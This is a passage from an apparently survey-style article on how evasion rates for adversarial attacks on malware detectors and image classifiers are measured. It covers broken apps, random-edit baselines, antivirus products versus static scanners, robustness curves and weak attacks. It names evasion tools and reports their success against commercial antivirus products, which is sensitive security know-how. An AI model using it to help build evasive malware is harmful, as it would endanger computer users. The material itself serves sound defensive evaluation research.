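| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Code copying (Pierazzi and colleagues), one fault fixed | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Code copying, two faults fixed | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker (Scano and colleagues) | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

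With one fault fixed, the code-copying attack evaded both detectors every time, but none of the tested apps ran. Its evasion rate was 100%, and its rate of working evasions was apparently zero. (For the version with both faults fixed, Scano and colleagues give the last figure as 32 in their table and 38 in their text.)

AdvDroidZero evaded the Drebin detector with 84% of apps. Scano and colleagues multiply this by the share of apps that kept their behaviour, a little over half, and get 48%. This calculation assumes that apps that evade detection are as likely as other apps to keep their behaviour.

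A strict test can also count failures against an attack that did not cause them. Of the four DroidBreaker apps that failed, two also broke when the researchers unpacked and repacked them unchanged, and the tracing software failed on the other two. Malware can also behave differently from one run to the next. *Tarallo* (2025), on an attack against detectors that monitor running programs, describes running each original and each modified file five times, with matching behaviour in 89% of cases. Putting unaltered files through the whole procedure shows how many would fail without an attack.

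Working code is only one requirement for a realistic attack. *REPLICANT* (2026) uses four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues proposed: the attacker must be able to make the edits in practice, the malware must keep its behaviour, the file must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive any processing before detection. A sandbox run tests only whether the malware keeps its behaviour. An attack that adds unused code, for example, may fail if the detector removes such code before computing features, even though every altered file works.

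The same problem arises with tables of data, such as loan applications. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a total debt that must equal the sum of its parts. An attack that changes only the total produces an impossible record, which a simple data check could reject. TabularBench, a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, discards such records. An attack can also change the correct answer. If it changes an applicant from employed to unemployed, refusing the loan may now be the right decision, so counting the refusal as an error would inflate the evasion rate.

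An attack tool's output can include duplicates and unchanged files. While preparing *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček found that, in one collection, the tool Pesidious had returned the same altered file for different inputs 2,143 times and had returned 443 files unchanged. Counting every output would have counted some files many times. The researchers removed these files, which can be found by comparing hashes. They did not test whether the remaining files worked, so some of their reported evasions may involve broken malware.

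### Random edits as a baseline

A tool that learns which edits to make should do better than one that chooses them at random. Anderson and colleagues compared the two on four groups of malware, with up to ten edits per file:

| Malware | Learned choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed files from VirusShare | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox | 19% | 18% |

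Each group had at most 200 files, so the differences are only about two to six files, which could be chance. The evasions showed a weakness in the detector, but they didn't show that learning helped. Song and colleagues later ran Gym-Malware on 5,000 files and again found almost the same evasion rate with and without learning. They think one reason is that Gym-Malware rewards every edit made before an evasion, including redundant ones, so it has trouble learning which edits matter.

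A learned attack strategy can beat random edits against the detector it was trained on but do worse than them against other detectors. In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, the best learned strategy evaded its target, a tree-based classifier, with 53.84% of files, compared with 36.88% for random edits. Against eight commercial antivirus engines, however, the learned strategy averaged 2.31% and random edits averaged 11.65%. Random edits did better against all eight engines, six of them by a wide margin. In *MERLIN* (2022), random edits also beat one of the two learning methods against a commercial antivirus product, though not the other. A comparison with random edits on one detector therefore doesn't show how the attack would compare on another.

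An even simpler baseline is to alter the file without touching its code. Scano and colleagues submitted 100 malicious Android apps to the roughly 70 antivirus engines on VirusTotal. On average, 27% of the engines flagged the original apps. Replacing only the apps' digital signatures, which changes the files' hashes, lowered this to 22%, and the full attack lowered it to 13%. Re-signing alone therefore accounted for 5 points of the 14-point drop. For a malware family called Joker, the number of engines fell from 23 to 14 after re-signing and to 8 after the full attack, so re-signing accounted for 9 of the 15 lost detections.

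For a fair comparison, the baseline needs the same files, available edits and number of attempts as the attack. Otherwise, a learning tool may score higher only because it had better edits to choose from. Song and colleagues compared MAB-Malware with random selection from the same edits. MAB-Malware still did much better against the machine-learning detectors. Against the commercial scanners, its evasion rate was 8 to 9 points higher on two products and barely higher on the third.

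### Static scanners and full antivirus products

As well as scanning files statically, a full antivirus product usually monitors programs as they run and may query the vendor's servers, so malware that evades the static scanner may still fail to infect a computer.

Song and colleagues tested this with 30 altered ransomware files that had evaded static scanners. When they ran the files on computers protected by the full products, all but one of the products blocked them. With that product, all 30 files got past the behaviour detector, encrypted the user's files and displayed a ransom demand. But the product's online version, which relies heavily on cloud services, detected all 30. The number of infections from the same 30 evasions therefore depended on the product and whether it was online. Song and colleagues call the test preliminary, and 30 files of one kind of malware aren't enough to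 establish a general infection rate.

VirusTotal results have a similar limitation. Anderson and colleagues warn that its engines don't represent vendors' full detection systems, and Košťál and Jureček note that these engines may lack features such as cloud-based analysis of running programs.

The gap can be even larger when researchers attack an open research classifier. In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, files made with MAB-Malware evaded EMBER's classifier 76.12% of the time but eight commercial engines only 2.61% of the time on average. Košťál and Jureček got 98.4% of the detected files in their family-labelled collection past EMBER by choosing the best result from six tool configurations, but most of the ten leading antivirus products they selected resisted the attacks well.

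EMBER also detected only 42.1% of the unaltered malware in that collection, whereas the newer EMBER2024 classifier detected 97.6%. The tools that Košťál and Jureček adapted to attack EMBER2024 had relatively little success. Anyone reporting an evasion rate should therefore state the detector's version, its detection rate before the attack and which parts of the product were running.

An evasion rate also depends on which files are tested. AdvDroidZero's 84% evasion rate against Drebin was measured on apps from 2018. On apps from 2020 to 2022, with a version of Drebin trained on newer data, the rate was 31%, even before any correction for broken apps.

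### One limit and one budget

For an attack on images, the evasion rate can depend heavily on the limit on the perturbation's size. Here are two invented attacks on a classifier that starts with 100% accuracy:

| Limit | Accuracy under attack A | Accuracy under attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 45% | 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 38% | 5% |

A paper would rank A first if it reported results only at a limit of 2, but B first if it reported them only at a limit of 4. A robustness curve avoids this problem by plotting accuracy against the limit. The curves show that A is better at finding small perturbations, while B makes better use of large ones. With straight lines between the points, the average accuracy between limits of 0 and 4 is 53.5% under A and 56.9% under B, so A is slightly stronger overall. The average doesn't show that the curves cross, so the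 whole curve is worth publishing.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses such curves to compare attacks. For each network, it combines the results of all the attacks into one curve showing the lowest accuracy any of them achieved at each limit. In the example, that curve would follow A at small limits and B at large ones. An attack's "optimality" depends on the area between its curve and this best-known curve, and a score of 1 means the two coincide. The score is relative, so it could fall if someone found a stronger attack. It also avoids a problem with comparing raw areas across networks, which is that those areas depend on each network's accuracy before the attack.

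Unequal computing budgets can distort rankings in the same way. If an attack has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, ten attempts give it about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. An attack with ten restarts could look much stronger than one with a single attempt, even if its method is no better. Cinà and colleagues give every attack the same budget, which covers both forward passes through the network and gradient calculations. They also keep the best perturbation found within that budget, even if a later step made it worse.

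Scano and colleagues' malware results show how much the number of queries allowed can affect a comparison between attacks. Against Drebin, with 10 queries to the detector per app, DroidBreaker evaded detection with 94% of the 2018 apps and AdvDroidZero with 65%. With 40 queries, DroidBreaker stayed at 94% and AdvDroidZero rose to 84%. The gap shrank from 29 points to 10 because DroidBreaker had already reached its highest rate.

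An evasion rate can also stay almost the same while the perturbation grows. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,500 combinations of networks, attacks, perturbation limits and medical image collections. It compared the success rate with the perturbation's L₂ size and with two measures of how closely the altered image resembles the original. The size and similarity measures correlated strongly with one another (at least 0.87 in absolute value) but only weakly with the success rate (at most 0.11). When perturbations made for one convolutional network were used against another, a sixteenfold increase in the limit raised the success rate only from 75.5% to 79.0%.

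Two attacks can therefore have nearly the same rate even if one leaves the image looking unchanged and the other adds obvious noise. But the rates in this study may be flat for a simpler reason, which is that the networks were already misclassifying many images before the attack. The networks had learned from ordinary photographs, and Curl and colleagues did not train them further on medical images. They also counted every misclassified image as a success and reported no error rate for the unaltered images. Random guessing among the nine tissue types in one of their collections would be wrong 89% of the time.

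The attacks probably had some effect, since success rates were higher on the networks used to create the perturbations. But it is unclear how much of the 75.5% came from errors the classifier would have made without an attack. A robustness curve that started at a perturbation limit of zero would have shown this. A curve can also be flat when the classifier starts out accurate. For example, the photograph classifier that Niu and colleagues attacked did no worse at a limit of 8 than at 2.

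### When the rate is too low

A weak attack produces the opposite error, because its low evasion rate makes the classifier look safer than it is. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, found this with PAD-SMA, a defence for Android malware detectors. In earlier tests, 15 attacks had each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changed features. Their new attack did much better:

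| Features the attack could change | Success rate against PAD-SMA |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 36.34% |
| Up to 50 | 89.79% |
| No limit | 94.56% |

Rounding is part of the explanation. The detector's features are yes-or-no values, but many attacks were designed for pixels and produce fractions. If an attack raises an absent feature from 0 to 0.3, ordinary rounding returns it to 0. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi took an existing attack that makes many small changes and replaced only its rounding step. With the better of two older rounding methods, the attack had succeeded against PAD-SMA 8.25% of the time; with the new one, it succeeded 36.82% of the time. Against a network with no defence, its success rate rose from 49.45% to 100%. With the older rounding, the undefended network might have seemed able to resist half of the attacks.

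Software faults can have the same effect. Cinà and colleagues compared implementations of APGD, a well-known image attack. On CIFAR-10, the version in one software library had an optimality of 90.9%, while another library's had 26%. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. In the Android tests by Scano and colleagues, the code-copying attack built only 4 of 100 apps for Drebin and none for Sec-SVM before they fixed its first fault. A tester who counted the other attempts as failed evasions would have concluded that both detectors were extremely robust.

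A detector can also learn to recognise the attack tool instead of the malware. Anderson and colleagues retrained their detector on altered ransomware, and the evasion rate for new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. They then noticed that their editing software left distinctive traces in the files, such as unusual section names. The retrained detector might have learned to flag those traces, and an attacker who used different software could then still evade it. Testing the detector on ransomware altered with a different tool would help show whether it had learned to recognise the malware or only the traces.

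The remedy for a weak attack is to try several strong ones, adapt them to the defence, and check that each works against an undefended classifier. But a high evasion rate from a stronger attack still needs the earlier checks. For example, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed only feature lists and built no apps, so their 94.56% evasion rate may be too high for working malware.
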